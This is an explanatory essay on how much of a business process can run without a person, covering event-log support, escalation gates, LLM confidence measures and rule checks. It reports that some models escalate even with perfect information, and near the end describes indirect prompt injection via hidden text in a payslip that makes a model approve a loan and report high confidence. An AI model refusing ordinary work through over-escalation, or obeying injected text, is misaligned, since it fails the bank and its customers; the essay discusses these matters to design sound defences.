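In their preprint *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) try to estimate from an event log, before a company builds anything, how much of a process could run without a person. They use the BPI Challenge 2019 log, which follows purchases at a multinational company from order to invoice payment. It contains 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events of 42 kinds. Half the cases have five events or fewer, and the longest has 990.

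A *state* describes each point in a case. In the coarsest version, the state is just the latest activity, such as "Record Invoice Receipt". A finer version adds the type of item and whether the company checks the invoice against the delivery. The finest also includes the amount, in five bands, and whether a person or a software system carried out the latest activity.

The *support* for a state is the number of times it occurs in the log, and the support for an action in that state is the number of times that action came next. If a state occurs 5,000 times and a price change follows 12 times, the log has plenty of evidence about the state but very little about when to change the price. *Blind mass* is the share of all recorded steps whose support is below a chosen limit, which is 1,000 in the table.

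| What the state includes | Number of states | Blind mass of states | Blind mass of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest activity | 42 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and invoice check | 190 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also amount and person or system | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Finer states therefore raise the share of thinly supported actions from 3.2% to 12.5%. The abstract instead compares 1.65% with 12.53% and wrongly attributes the increase to the finer states. Both of those figures are for the finest states, and they differ because one uses a limit of 50 examples and the other a limit of 1,000.

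A coarse state can hide how few examples the log has of some cases, because it mixes cases that need different treatment. For example, a €50 order and a €500,000 order may have the same latest activity, but the log may contain few examples of what to do with the larger one. But splitting states further always makes the counts smaller, even if the split is irrelevant to the decision. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a blind mass of about 95% for 275 hospital admissions, using a threshold of five examples. That is unsurprising with so few admissions and such detailed diagnosis codes. Blind mass is informative only if the states reflect differences that matter for the action.

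High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on thinly supported states. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as the average of the accuracy on well-supported and thinly supported states, weighted by how common each is. If a system is right 95% of the time overall and 99% of the time on the 87.5% of steps with good support, it is right only 67% of the time on the rest.

The log can also be used to estimate roughly how often new kinds of case will appear. Under the *Good–Turing* estimate, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 40 of 1,000 past loans had a combination of purpose, size and customer type that occurred only once, about 4% of future loans should have a new combination. Both papers instead calculate their blind masses from the frequencies in the log, which gives unseen states no weight.

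### Steps that pass and cases that pass

The gate in *The Stochastic Gap* escalates a step if the state has too few examples (fewer than 50 in the main results), the entropy of the next step is too high, or too much money is at stake. It scores the amount of money on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and escalates above 0.6. If the largest average amount for any state were €1 million, a score of 0.6 would correspond to about €4,000.

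The paper stresses support for actions, but the gate checks only support for states. If a state has 50 examples and an entropy of up to 2 bits, the system could take an action that appears only 13 times for that state in the log.

An entropy limit of 2 bits is also lenient, since it admits a state with four equally likely next steps, where the system would be right a quarter of the time. Entropy also doesn't reliably rank states by how likely the system is to be right. A state with two equally likely next steps has an entropy of 1 bit. A state where the most common next step has a 60% chance and five others have 8% each has an entropy of 1.9 bits. A limit of 1.5 bits would let the system act in the first state, where it would be right 50% of the time, and escalate the second, where it would be right 60% of the time. A gate based on the costs of errors and reviews should use the probability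 of the most likely next step instead of entropy.

| Entropy limit | Steps that pass the gate | Cases that pass at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

At 2 bits, nearly three quarters of the steps in the full log pass, but half of the cases would still need a person at least once. If steps passed independently, about 20% of cases with five decisions would pass at every step. The actual share is much higher because the steps that need a person tend to occur in the same cases.

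The jump from 7.1% to 49.6% mostly comes from a few common states. In the later cases that Pal and Bhattacharya kept for testing, 33 states with an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases went through at least one of them. Most of these states involve creating an order item, recording a delivery or recording an invoice. As long as the gate escalates them, most cases will need a person.

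A company could also estimate at the start of a case whether the case will need a person. If 300 of 1,000 continuations sampled with the method by Mustroph and colleagues never reach a state that the gate escalates, the case has roughly a 30% chance of finishing without a person. If that chance is low, assigning an employee at once may be better than interrupting several people later. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) adds decision rules mined from the log to this kind of forecast, which could help because these rules determine which branch a case takes.

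### Results on later cases

Pal and Bhattacharya then tested a simple simulated agent. It learned from the 201,387 cases that finished first and ran on the remaining 50,347. Whenever a state passed the gate, the agent chose the action that had most often followed that state in the earlier cases. A choice counted as correct if it matched the next recorded step.

| Entropy limit | Accuracy of automatic steps | Escalations per case | Cases without a mismatch | Cases with neither mismatch nor escalation |
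|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

At 2 bits, 42.3% of these later cases stayed inside the gate from start to finish, but only 16.1% did so without a mismatch. The 49.6% in the table includes cases with escalations and assumes that the person who handles each escalation always gets it right. It matches the share of cases in the full log that pass the gate at every step only by coincidence. Multiplying the estimated step accuracies had predicted 40.4% rather than 49.6%, so correct steps cluster within cases here too.

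The accuracy of 63.7% is low for a system that acts alone. By the cost threshold, automating these steps would break even, on average, if an error cost about 2.75 times as much as a review. At the costs in the earlier loan example, €400 per error and €100 per review, each automated step would cost €145 on average, so having a person handle every step would be cheaper.

The agent does even worse on the extra steps that a looser limit lets it take without review. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 0.76 reviews per case but adds about 0.39 mismatches, so the agent matches the log on only 48% of the extra steps. The change would be worthwhile only if an error cost less than about twice as much as a review. It also raises the share of fully automatic cases from 3.3% to 16.1%, and a company that looked only at that increase would overlook the added mismatches.

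These averages include some states where the next step is nearly certain, and automating those could still be worthwhile. The agent's estimated accuracy was within 4 percentage points of its actual accuracy at every entropy limit tested, though always too high in the published results. The small gap is encouraging for a gate that uses the estimate directly, although errors in different states may cancel out.

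### Matching the log is not the same as being right

The 63.7% could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often the agent makes an acceptable choice. It could be too low because a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. For example, if the invoice and the goods arrive on the same day, employees may be able to record them in either order. The estimate could also be too high, because the agent may have matched some employees' choices by copying their mistakes.

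Many of the steps record events rather than choices. For example, whether a delivery or an invoice comes next in the log often depends on which the supplier sends first. An agent doesn't need to predict this, since it can wait and record whatever arrives. High entropy at such a point reflects chance outside the company, and escalating the step wouldn't help because an employee doesn't know what will arrive either. A better audit would separate the company's decisions from the events it only records.

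The agent is also much simpler than the systems companies would use. It uses only the latest step and whatever earlier history the state includes, and it can't read an invoice or an email. A better model might be right more often in the same states. But the test returns the agent to the recorded path after every mismatch, so an early error can't lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. This wouldn't reduce the number of flawless cases, which have no earlier errors, but it could make the flawed ones much worse.

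Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their test can't replace a trial of a working system. Their study is a single preprint based on one company's log, so its method of comparing steps with whole cases is more useful to others than its percentages.

Other processes may allow much more automation. Upstart (2026), an American company whose software assesses loan applications for banks and credit unions, claims in its *Third Quarter 2026 Results* that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". If a case had six independent steps, each would have to run without a person 98.3% of the time for 90% of cases to be fully automated. But the figure covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out any application that an employee examined and declined. It also doesn't account for work by the banks' own staff or measure how many decisions were right.

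### Where to put the checks

Checking each step can stop errors from accumulating, but only if the checks are good enough. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a step is right with probability p, its reliability after a check is

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where c is the share of errors the check catches, r the share of those it repairs, f the share of correct steps it wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the "correction" spoils.

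If six steps are each right 95% of the time, 73.5% of cases are flawless. A check on each step raises that share to 82.5% if it catches 70% of errors, repairs 80% of those, flags 5% of correct steps and spoils a fifth of the correct steps it flags. If it flags 20% of correct steps instead, the share falls to 69%, which is worse than having no check.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) compared checks at different points in a chain of four language-model agents. Of 346 errors, 60.7% remained without checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every hand-off. The paper concludes that timing matters more than method. But the final check could only detect errors, while the others passed corrections to the next agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a final check would do if it could send work back.

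*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of AI steps in which a worker checks only the final result, and the AI repeats the whole chain until that result is right. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected checking time is t / (q₁ × … × qₙ). A longer chain avoids more intermediate checks but needs more attempts on average.

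In one example from Demirer and colleagues, a step takes a person 8 minutes (the paper gives no unit, so minutes are assumed here), while checking the AI's version takes 6 and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. One such step takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, so the person should do it. Two in a row need only one check, and the AI gets both right 49% of the time, so they take 6 / 0.49 = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. If a step that the AI does badly separates them, the saving disappears. How much of a case can run unattended therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as on how many the AI can do. Demirer and colleagues also find that steps done by AI tend to sit next to each other in real workflows, which fits the model but doesn't prove that the saved checks are the reason.

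The model assumes that the final check catches every error, takes no longer for a longer chain, and comes before any harm is done. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) drops the single check at the end. It adds up the time a person needs to confirm the work, find the first error and correct it, and the time the agent needs to redo the later steps. It then works backwards from the last step to find where checks would keep that total lowest. But some steps in a business process can't be redone. A bank can repeat an affordability calculation, but it can't simply rerun a loan payout, so a check just before the payout is worth more than one just after it.

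## How well do language-model agents know when to escalate?

A model trained on an event log gives a probability with every forecast, and a gate can compare that probability with a threshold. A language model answers in text, so a bank that has one read a loan application might get "Approve, the income covers the repayments", with no indication of how likely that answer is to be right. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a customer database or an email account, so it may then carry out the decision itself.

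The simplest way to add a gate is to tell the agent to ask a person when it is unsure. The bank then doesn't know how unsure the agent must be before it asks, because that threshold is inside the model.

### Leaving the decision to the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this hidden threshold in eight models from four families. They used records of real decisions and outcomes, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first made a prediction, then was given that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

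The prompt also included a measure of how reliable the model's information was. For example, a loan prompt might include the fact that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared prompts with different accuracy figures to estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table uses the cost formula for a gate to calculate the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be right.

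| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The researchers didn't tell the models what an error or a review cost. GPT-5-nano behaved as if errors cost about five times as much as GPT-5-mini's behavior implied, although both models come from OpenAI. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A threshold over 100% means that, on the straight line the researchers fitted, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even with perfect information. Some of the curves weren't straight, and a few rose where they should have fallen, so these figures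 are rough summaries. Newer models have since appeared, and a bank would have to measure their thresholds.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the prompt stated an accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but it was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

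This measure of confidence is indirect, because a model may escalate more often when the prompt contains less information. The subject can also affect how often it escalates. In a test with moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference. An agent might likewise escalate an easy loan application because it mentions an illness. For the loans, a model's decision counted as accurate if it matched the lender's, whether or not the customer later repaid.

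### Teaching a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to change the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting, and let them reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
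|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is a weak baseline, since a model that doesn't know the costs can't be expected to find the right threshold. The second row is more informative. Giving Qwen the cost alone barely changed what it did, but giving it the cost and having it reason for longer raised its score by almost 17 points. Even then, it made the more expensive choice about one time in five, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

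Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

Without the accuracy figure, the score fell from 100% to about 84%. The model still followed the calculation but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over several cost ratios, and it overstates how well the model decides. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so these guesses lead to escalation, which is usually right. If an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, so the same guesses nearly always lead the model to act, and the score was only 48% to 68%.

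The training therefore taught the model to do the arithmetic but did not improve its estimates of its own accuracy. A bank can compare a probability with a threshold in one line of code, without a language model, but it still needs a way to estimate the probability.

### Where a probability can come from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the prompt ends with a question whose possible answers are A (approve), B (decline) and C (ask for documents), and the model gives these letters probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.06. These add up to 0.96, because other tokens get the remaining 0.04. Dividing 0.72 by 0.96 gives a 75% confidence in approving.

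A model's confidence is harder to measure when it answers in free text. The usual method averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over the whole answer. But the model may split its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Approve" and "The loan can go ahead", so it can appear less certain than it is.

The bank can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask a second model to judge the answer. It can run the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, which requires a way to recognise answers that mean the same thing. It can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the language model as it finishes an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the bank can't access those numbers, it can train a similar classifier on the text of the question and answer.

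| Source of confidence | What it requires | Extra cost per decision | Works with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option or token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none | Only if the provider returns them |
| Stated percentage | A change to the prompt | A few tokens | Yes |
| Agreement between samples | A way to compare meanings | A full run for each sample | Yes |
| Second model as judge | Another model, or a second call to the same one | One call | Yes |
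| Probe | Access to internal states, and answers marked right or wrong | Almost none | No |
| Classifier trained on text | Answers marked right or wrong | One run of a small model | Yes |

Oh, Park and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) that most leading models don't consistently return their probabilities. Sampling, which means running a model several times and checking whether the results agree, works with any model. But it takes a lot of computation for an agent, because each sample may repeat dozens of steps. It is also risky if those steps have real effects, such as emailing a customer, because each sample could repeat them. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage avoids both problems, but no theory explains why the number should be right.

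### Good calibration with almost no automation

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares most of these sources by how much work each would let a system automate. It leaves out agreement between samples because that method requires generating several answers to each question. One small model, Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, answered 81% of the 10,705 test questions correctly. For about 98% of the questions, the answer appears in a passage the model has just read.

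For each source of confidence, the researchers looked for a threshold above which 95% of the answers were right. They repeated this on six other sets of questions, where the model got 65% right. In the table, resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Automated at 95% accuracy | Automated on other collections |
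|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best classifier trained on text | 0.30 | 0.06 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% |

The judge had a much lower calibration error than the probe, yet it could automate almost nothing. Its scores stayed close to the overall accuracy of 81%, so they were well calibrated but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also took only 13 values across the questions, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. The probe's scores were too low on average, partly because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers, but they ranked the answers well. Platt scaling reduced the probe's calibration error to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

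At the 95% target, the probe also made human review more productive. Of the answers it sent to a person, 43% were wrong, compared with 24% for the best text classifier. Finding mistakes more often gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

The probe's value depends on the costs of reviews and errors. If a review costs €100, an error costs €400 and reviewers are always right, acting on every one of 1,000 answers without review would cost about €76,000 in errors. Of the accuracy targets tested, 90% is the cheapest at these costs. With that target, the probe reduces the total cost to about €49,000 and the best text classifier reduces it to about €55,000. This difference is much smaller, in relative terms, than the one between 62.1% and 22.7%. If an error costs €2,000, the cheapest target is 97%, and the totals are about €85,000 with the probe and €98,000 with the classifier. The bank gains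 most from a probe when errors are expensive, but with a closed model it could still get much of the benefit from a text classifier.

A threshold can also perform worse on new answers than on those used to choose it. The researchers chose each threshold using nine tenths of the test answers and checked it on the rest. The probe met all its targets, but one text classifier with a target of 97% reached only 94.2%, so it made nearly twice as many errors as intended. A change in the questions is a bigger risk. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, 95% of the probe's accepted answers were right on the original questions, compared with 88% on the other collections. The 20.7% in the table is what remained after the researchers chose a new threshold using the new questions, which requires answers that somebody has already marked.

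These results are for one small model and one kind of task. Finding an answer in a passage is more like reading an applicant's income from a payslip than deciding whether to lend. On the 164 test questions about common misconceptions, which had no passage, the judge and the probe performed too similarly to tell which was better. The judge was also the same small model that answered the questions, so a larger judge might do far better. The probe needed about 75,000 marked answers for training. A bank may have that many for payslips but is unlikely to for unusual loans.

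### A sales assistant with a gate in code

Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, built a complete gate around option probabilities. Their system helps a salesperson with price quotes to business customers, who may ask for a bigger discount, a larger quantity or more time to pay. It runs on one desktop computer with open models, so the probabilities are available and customer data stays in the company. For each request, it works as follows:

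1. Code calculates the new price and profit margin. If the margin is below 5% or the discount above 8%, a fixed rule sends the decision to a manager.
2. Otherwise, a language model answers two multiple-choice questions: whether to commit to the quote, commit with conditions or hold, and whether a manager should see it. The prompt includes eight similar past cases and how they turned out.
3. If the probability of either answer is too low, a second model reconsiders that question after some written reasoning.
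4. If the second model's probability is also too low, the salesperson decides.

Liu and Du used a separate set of cases to set each threshold as low as they could while keeping errors among the accepted answers to 10%. They then tested the system on 500 simulated sales episodes with 1,512 decisions. They counted a decision as risky if the margin fell below 5% at the next day's costs. The table shows where the decisions went and how many were risky without breaking a fixed rule.

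| Route | Decisions | Share | Risky, with no rule to catch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a manager by fixed rule | 643 | 42.5% | – |
| To the salesperson because of low confidence | 295 | 19.5% | 23 |
| Settled automatically, by passing the case to a manager | 53 | 3.5% | 11 |
| Settled automatically, with no person involved | 521 | 34.5% | 15 |

Liu and Du report that the system settled 38.0% of decisions automatically. That figure includes the 53 cases that the model confidently passed to a manager, so only 34.5% were completed without a person.

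The option probabilities were well calibrated, with an error of 0.016 on whether to commit. The same model's confidence ratings, given as numbers from 0 to 100, had an error of 0.125. Both figures cover all 1,512 decisions, including those that the fixed rules had already removed from the model's control, so calibration on the remaining decisions may differ.

The system was well calibrated but still missed 15 of the 49 risky cases, partly because of the 10% error target. Only 49 of the 869 decisions outside the fixed rules were risky, so a model that never asked for a manager would be wrong on 5.6% of them and meet the target while missing every risky case. A limit on the overall error rate gives little protection against rare, serious mistakes, as with the few intensive-care patients in the hospital data. The company could instead set the threshold from the cost of a bad quote, or limit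 the share of risky cases the system may miss.

The gate found somewhat more risky decisions than random selection would have. Of the 295 decisions it sent to the salesperson, 23 (7.8%) were risky. The rate for all decisions outside the rules was 5.6%, so a random selection of the same size would have included about 17. The model's own referrals to a manager were more selective, with 11 of 53 (21%) being risky. That is about five referrals for each risky case found, so the referrals save money if a bad quote costs more than five times as much as a manager's review and the manager prevents the loss.

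That second condition is doubtful here. Whether a case is risky depends on tomorrow's costs, which neither the salesperson nor the manager knows. The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, and a person who sees the same figures can do little more than ask for a larger safety margin, which a fixed rule could also do.

The second model added almost nothing. It settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit. Liu and Du also compared the two models' choices on 53 decisions the first model had taken itself, and the choices matched every time. To keep the second model's errors within 10%, they had to set its threshold at 99.7%. The threshold is probably this high because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers the multiple-choice question. By then, its reasoning already supports one answer, so that answer gets a probability close to 100% even if the reasoning is wrong. A bank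 that wants a usable probability from a model that reasons at length should check for this effect.

The similar past cases were more useful. With eight of them, the model ranked a risky case above a safe one 78% of the time, compared with 63% without them and 50% by chance. Liu and Du got better results when they searched for similar cases by comparing margins, discounts and recent changes in cost. Their first method, comparing the wording of requests, mostly found customers who had written in the same way.

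Stated confidence also did better here than in the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, ranking risky cases above safe ones 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the full system. The model had 35 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, so the poor results for stated confidence in small models may not carry over to larger ones. The confidence scores would still need recalibrating before a gate could use them.

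### Confidence over a long task

A quote needs one or two answers, but an agent that handles a customer's complaint may take dozens of actions, and the bank wants to know during the work whether the case is going wrong. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They averaged the agent's uncertainty over all its actions in each run and checked how often a successful run had a lower average than a failed one. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

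| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 62% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 47% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 65% | 58% |

Most of these results are too close to 50% for the method to work as a gate. The correlation between confidence and success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks. Both models have newer successors or competitors, but a better model would not remove one weakness of the method. Averaging across steps hides a single bad step, which can be enough to ruin a case. Suppose an agent takes 20 independent steps, with a 99% chance of getting each of 19 steps right and a 50% chance of getting the other one right. The average is 96.6%, but the chance that every step is right is only 41%.

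Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe methods that give more weight to decisive steps or track how much uncertainty each step inherits from earlier ones. These methods still have to account for what the agent learns during the task. If an agent doesn't know which of two accounts a customer means, asking her removes the uncertainty. A method that only adds up uncertainty across steps would rate the conversation less reliable after the question than before. Oh and colleagues found that on the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than late in successful ones, so falling uncertainty doesn't show that the agent has solved the problem.

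An agent can also be uncertain between two acceptable actions, such as calling a customer and emailing her. If it gives each a 50% probability, its token probabilities would look the same as if one of them were a serious mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data in which someone has judged every step, but only 4 of the 44 test collections that Oh and colleagues examined include such judgements.

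Calibrated confidence at each step doesn't solve the problem either, because the chance that a whole case succeeds also depends on whether errors at different steps fall in the same cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give an example of two steps that each have a correctly calibrated confidence of 50%. The chance that both succeed is 50% if they always succeed in the same cases, but zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

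Lin and colleagues therefore propose checking confidence separately at fixed points in a task, each time comparing it with the task's final result. Pooling those points can hide errors, because too little confidence early in a task can cancel out too much confidence later, as with the car and home improvement loans.

This late overconfidence appeared in tests with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. A plausible explanation is that easy cases finish early, so a case still open at step 40 is more likely to fail. A bank could start with a step counter, which costs nothing and works with any model, and adopt a more elaborate score only if that score does better on completed cases.

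### What the agent should do with its doubt

Escalation is only one response to a low score, and the right one depends on the cause. Lin and colleagues distinguish several, which in a loan application could look like this:

- The customer's request is ambiguous. The agent should ask her which loan she means.
- The agent lacks a fact, such as the bank's current rule for self-employed applicants. It should look the rule up, or escalate if it can't find it.
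- A tool gives unreliable results, such as two credit checks that disagree. It should repeat the query or use another source.
- An early mistake has spread, as when a misread income has already entered the affordability check. It should go back to that step, since checking only the latest one won't help.
- Another agent has passed on a wrong claim with confidence. Agreement among several agents is weak evidence if they all use the same model or the same document.

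An agent can't determine from a single confidence score which of these applies. Zhang and colleagues add that most methods for deciding about tools cover only whether to use one, not what to do when its result is wrong. An agent that looks up a customer in an outdated database may become more confident but less accurate.

### Stopping halfway

Shaikh tested whether a small model can hand over a task before it finishes a bad answer. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, worked on 257 short programming tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each program was correct. While the small model was writing, a simple classifier estimated its chance of success from the token probabilities so far. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the large model took over.

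The classifier did no better than chance at the start of an answer, but by the end it ranked a successful answer above a failed one 76% of the time. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, the model briefly appeared as certain about wrong answers as about right ones, or more so, but the classifier's performance stayed steady because it used the average since the start. At one threshold, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone.

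This approach reached about 75% with 30.2% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding. The saving in money could be quite different, because Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, although each token from the large model takes more computation. The experiment covers one pair of models and one run. In a business process, the more important benefit may be that the agent stops before it acts, but a program that hasn't been run is easier to abandon than a case in which the agent has already written to the customer.

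In the experiment, the large model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the small model had failed. Even a perfect gate, escalating only the tasks the small model would fail, would therefore have achieved an overall success rate of only 83.3%. Shaikh's earlier simulation had assumed that the stronger model was equally reliable on every task, which was far from true here.

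## When should a person decide, and what does that person add?

The formula for the gate's threshold includes the reviewer's error rate because reviewers make mistakes too. The formula applies only when the bank is free to choose the cheaper option. For some decisions, the bank's own rules or the law require a person to decide, however confident the system is.

### Checking a rule before an action

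Calvanese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of frame. An operational frame lists the steps for doing the work, while a normative frame covers what an agent must, may and must not do. In their example, an agent rejects student assignments that arrive late. An operational frame might tell it to look up the student's name, record the rejection in a database and send an email. A normative frame could forbid it to delete a rejected assignment without telling the student, but leave it free to choose its own steps.

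Software can check many such rules before the agent acts. A working group in the seminar report by De Giacomo and colleagues describes a retailer whose agent may add a gift of chocolate or wine to an order, but never wine for an underage customer. The group would write this rule in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language for statements about finite sequences of events. Existing tools can turn a rule in this language into an automaton, a small program that changes state as events occur.

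Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve each loan before it is paid out. The automaton starts in the state "not approved" and moves to "approved" when an employee approves the loan. If the loan is paid out first, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. The software tests each proposed action on a copy of the automaton and blocks the action if the copy ends up in "broken", regardless of how confident the agent is.

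Rules about what must happen later are harder to check. If the bank has to send a letter after every decline, it breaks the rule only when the case closes without one. Suppose a second rule forbids any message to the customer once fraud investigators have frozen the case. Declining a frozen application doesn't immediately break either rule, but the bank can no longer follow both. Software can detect this in advance by combining the two rules' automata and checking whether the case can still end without a violation.

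Rules about amounts of money are even harder to check. The working group gives the example of a rule that an item's price must not rise from one proposal to the next. Checking it requires reasoning about quantities over time. A spending limit can also cover many cases. If a department may spend €25,000 a month and each of its three agents may spend €10,000, the agents can exceed the department's limit by up to €5,000 while staying within their own. Limiting each agent to €8,333 prevents this, but it would also block a sensible €9,000 purchase in a month when the other two agents have bought nothing.

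### Why some limits should not depend on confidence

A loan officer who may lend up to €50,000 needs a second signature for a larger loan, even if she is certain that the customer will repay. Her certainty does not give her more authority, and the same applies to software. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a company that creates and pays all purchase orders through one central system, which requires two people to approve each one. An agent that can place orders only through this system cannot bypass that requirement.

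Irreversible actions also need fixed rules, in their case because it is hard to show that a system is reliable enough to take them alone. Suppose a bank loses €15,000 when it pays out to a fraudster's account, and a check by an employee costs €20. By the cost formula, the system should pay out alone only if it estimates at least a 99.87% probability that the payout is correct. The bank would need about 2,250 payouts without a single error to show that the system is right that often, and it would have to start again after any substantial change to the system. The bank doesn't need such an estimate if it requires an employee to confirm every new account number.

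An attacker may also be able to manipulate a model's reported confidence. Calvanese and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. Hidden text in a payslip could make a language model approve a loan and report high confidence. A limit in separate code still holds. The pricing rules in Liu and Du's sales assistant, for example, would still hold because they were applied outside the model.

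Practitioners set similar limits on what agents should do alone. *Agentic Business Process Management: Practitioner Perspectives on Agent Governance in Business Processes* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who work on process management and automation. They would let agents handle low-risk tasks such as preparing data, but would restrict their ability to change systems or message people outside the company. One said that an agent shouldn't change source systems or install applications by itself, because other teams manage those and have to coordinate. Several suggested starting with simple tasks and giving agents more freedom as trust grows. However, most worked for large multinational organisations and none had practical experience with agentic AI, so the interviews are evidence of what such companies expect to need rather than of what has worked.

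### When rules flood the reviewers

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Calvanese and colleagues warn that overly rigid limits reduce an agent's ability to adapt. Rigid limits can also fill the review queue with routine cases. In Liu and Du's test, the pricing rules alone sent 42.5% of decisions to a manager.

Suppose a gate escalates 100 of 1,000 loan applications because the system is unsure, and the system would have been wrong on 30 of those 100. The bank then requires an employee to review every loan above €20,000. This rule adds 400 reviews, but the system would have been wrong on only 8 of these. If a review costs €100, the rule costs €40,000 and prevents at most 8 errors, so it pays for itself only if an error on a large loan costs at least €5,000.

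The extra cases may also make reviewers worse at finding errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading loan files is a different task, but the effect could easily be similar. In the example, the rule reduces the error rate in the queue from 30% to 7.6%. If this raised the share of errors that reviewers miss from 10% to 30%, they would catch about 27 errors with or without the rule, but the bank would pay for 500 reviews with it instead of 100.

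This is also a problem for a common idea of human oversight. Dumas and colleagues describe people in an autonomous system as supervisors who may step in only to prevent undesired consequences. If the system is good, such a supervisor watches a long series of correct decisions, and people in the experiment missed the most under those conditions.

Narrower rules help because they catch specific risks, such as an account number that changed in the last week, while a rule covering every payout mostly catches ordinary customers. The bank can also queue signatures required by a rule separately from cases where the system is unsure, so employees know which ones need investigation.

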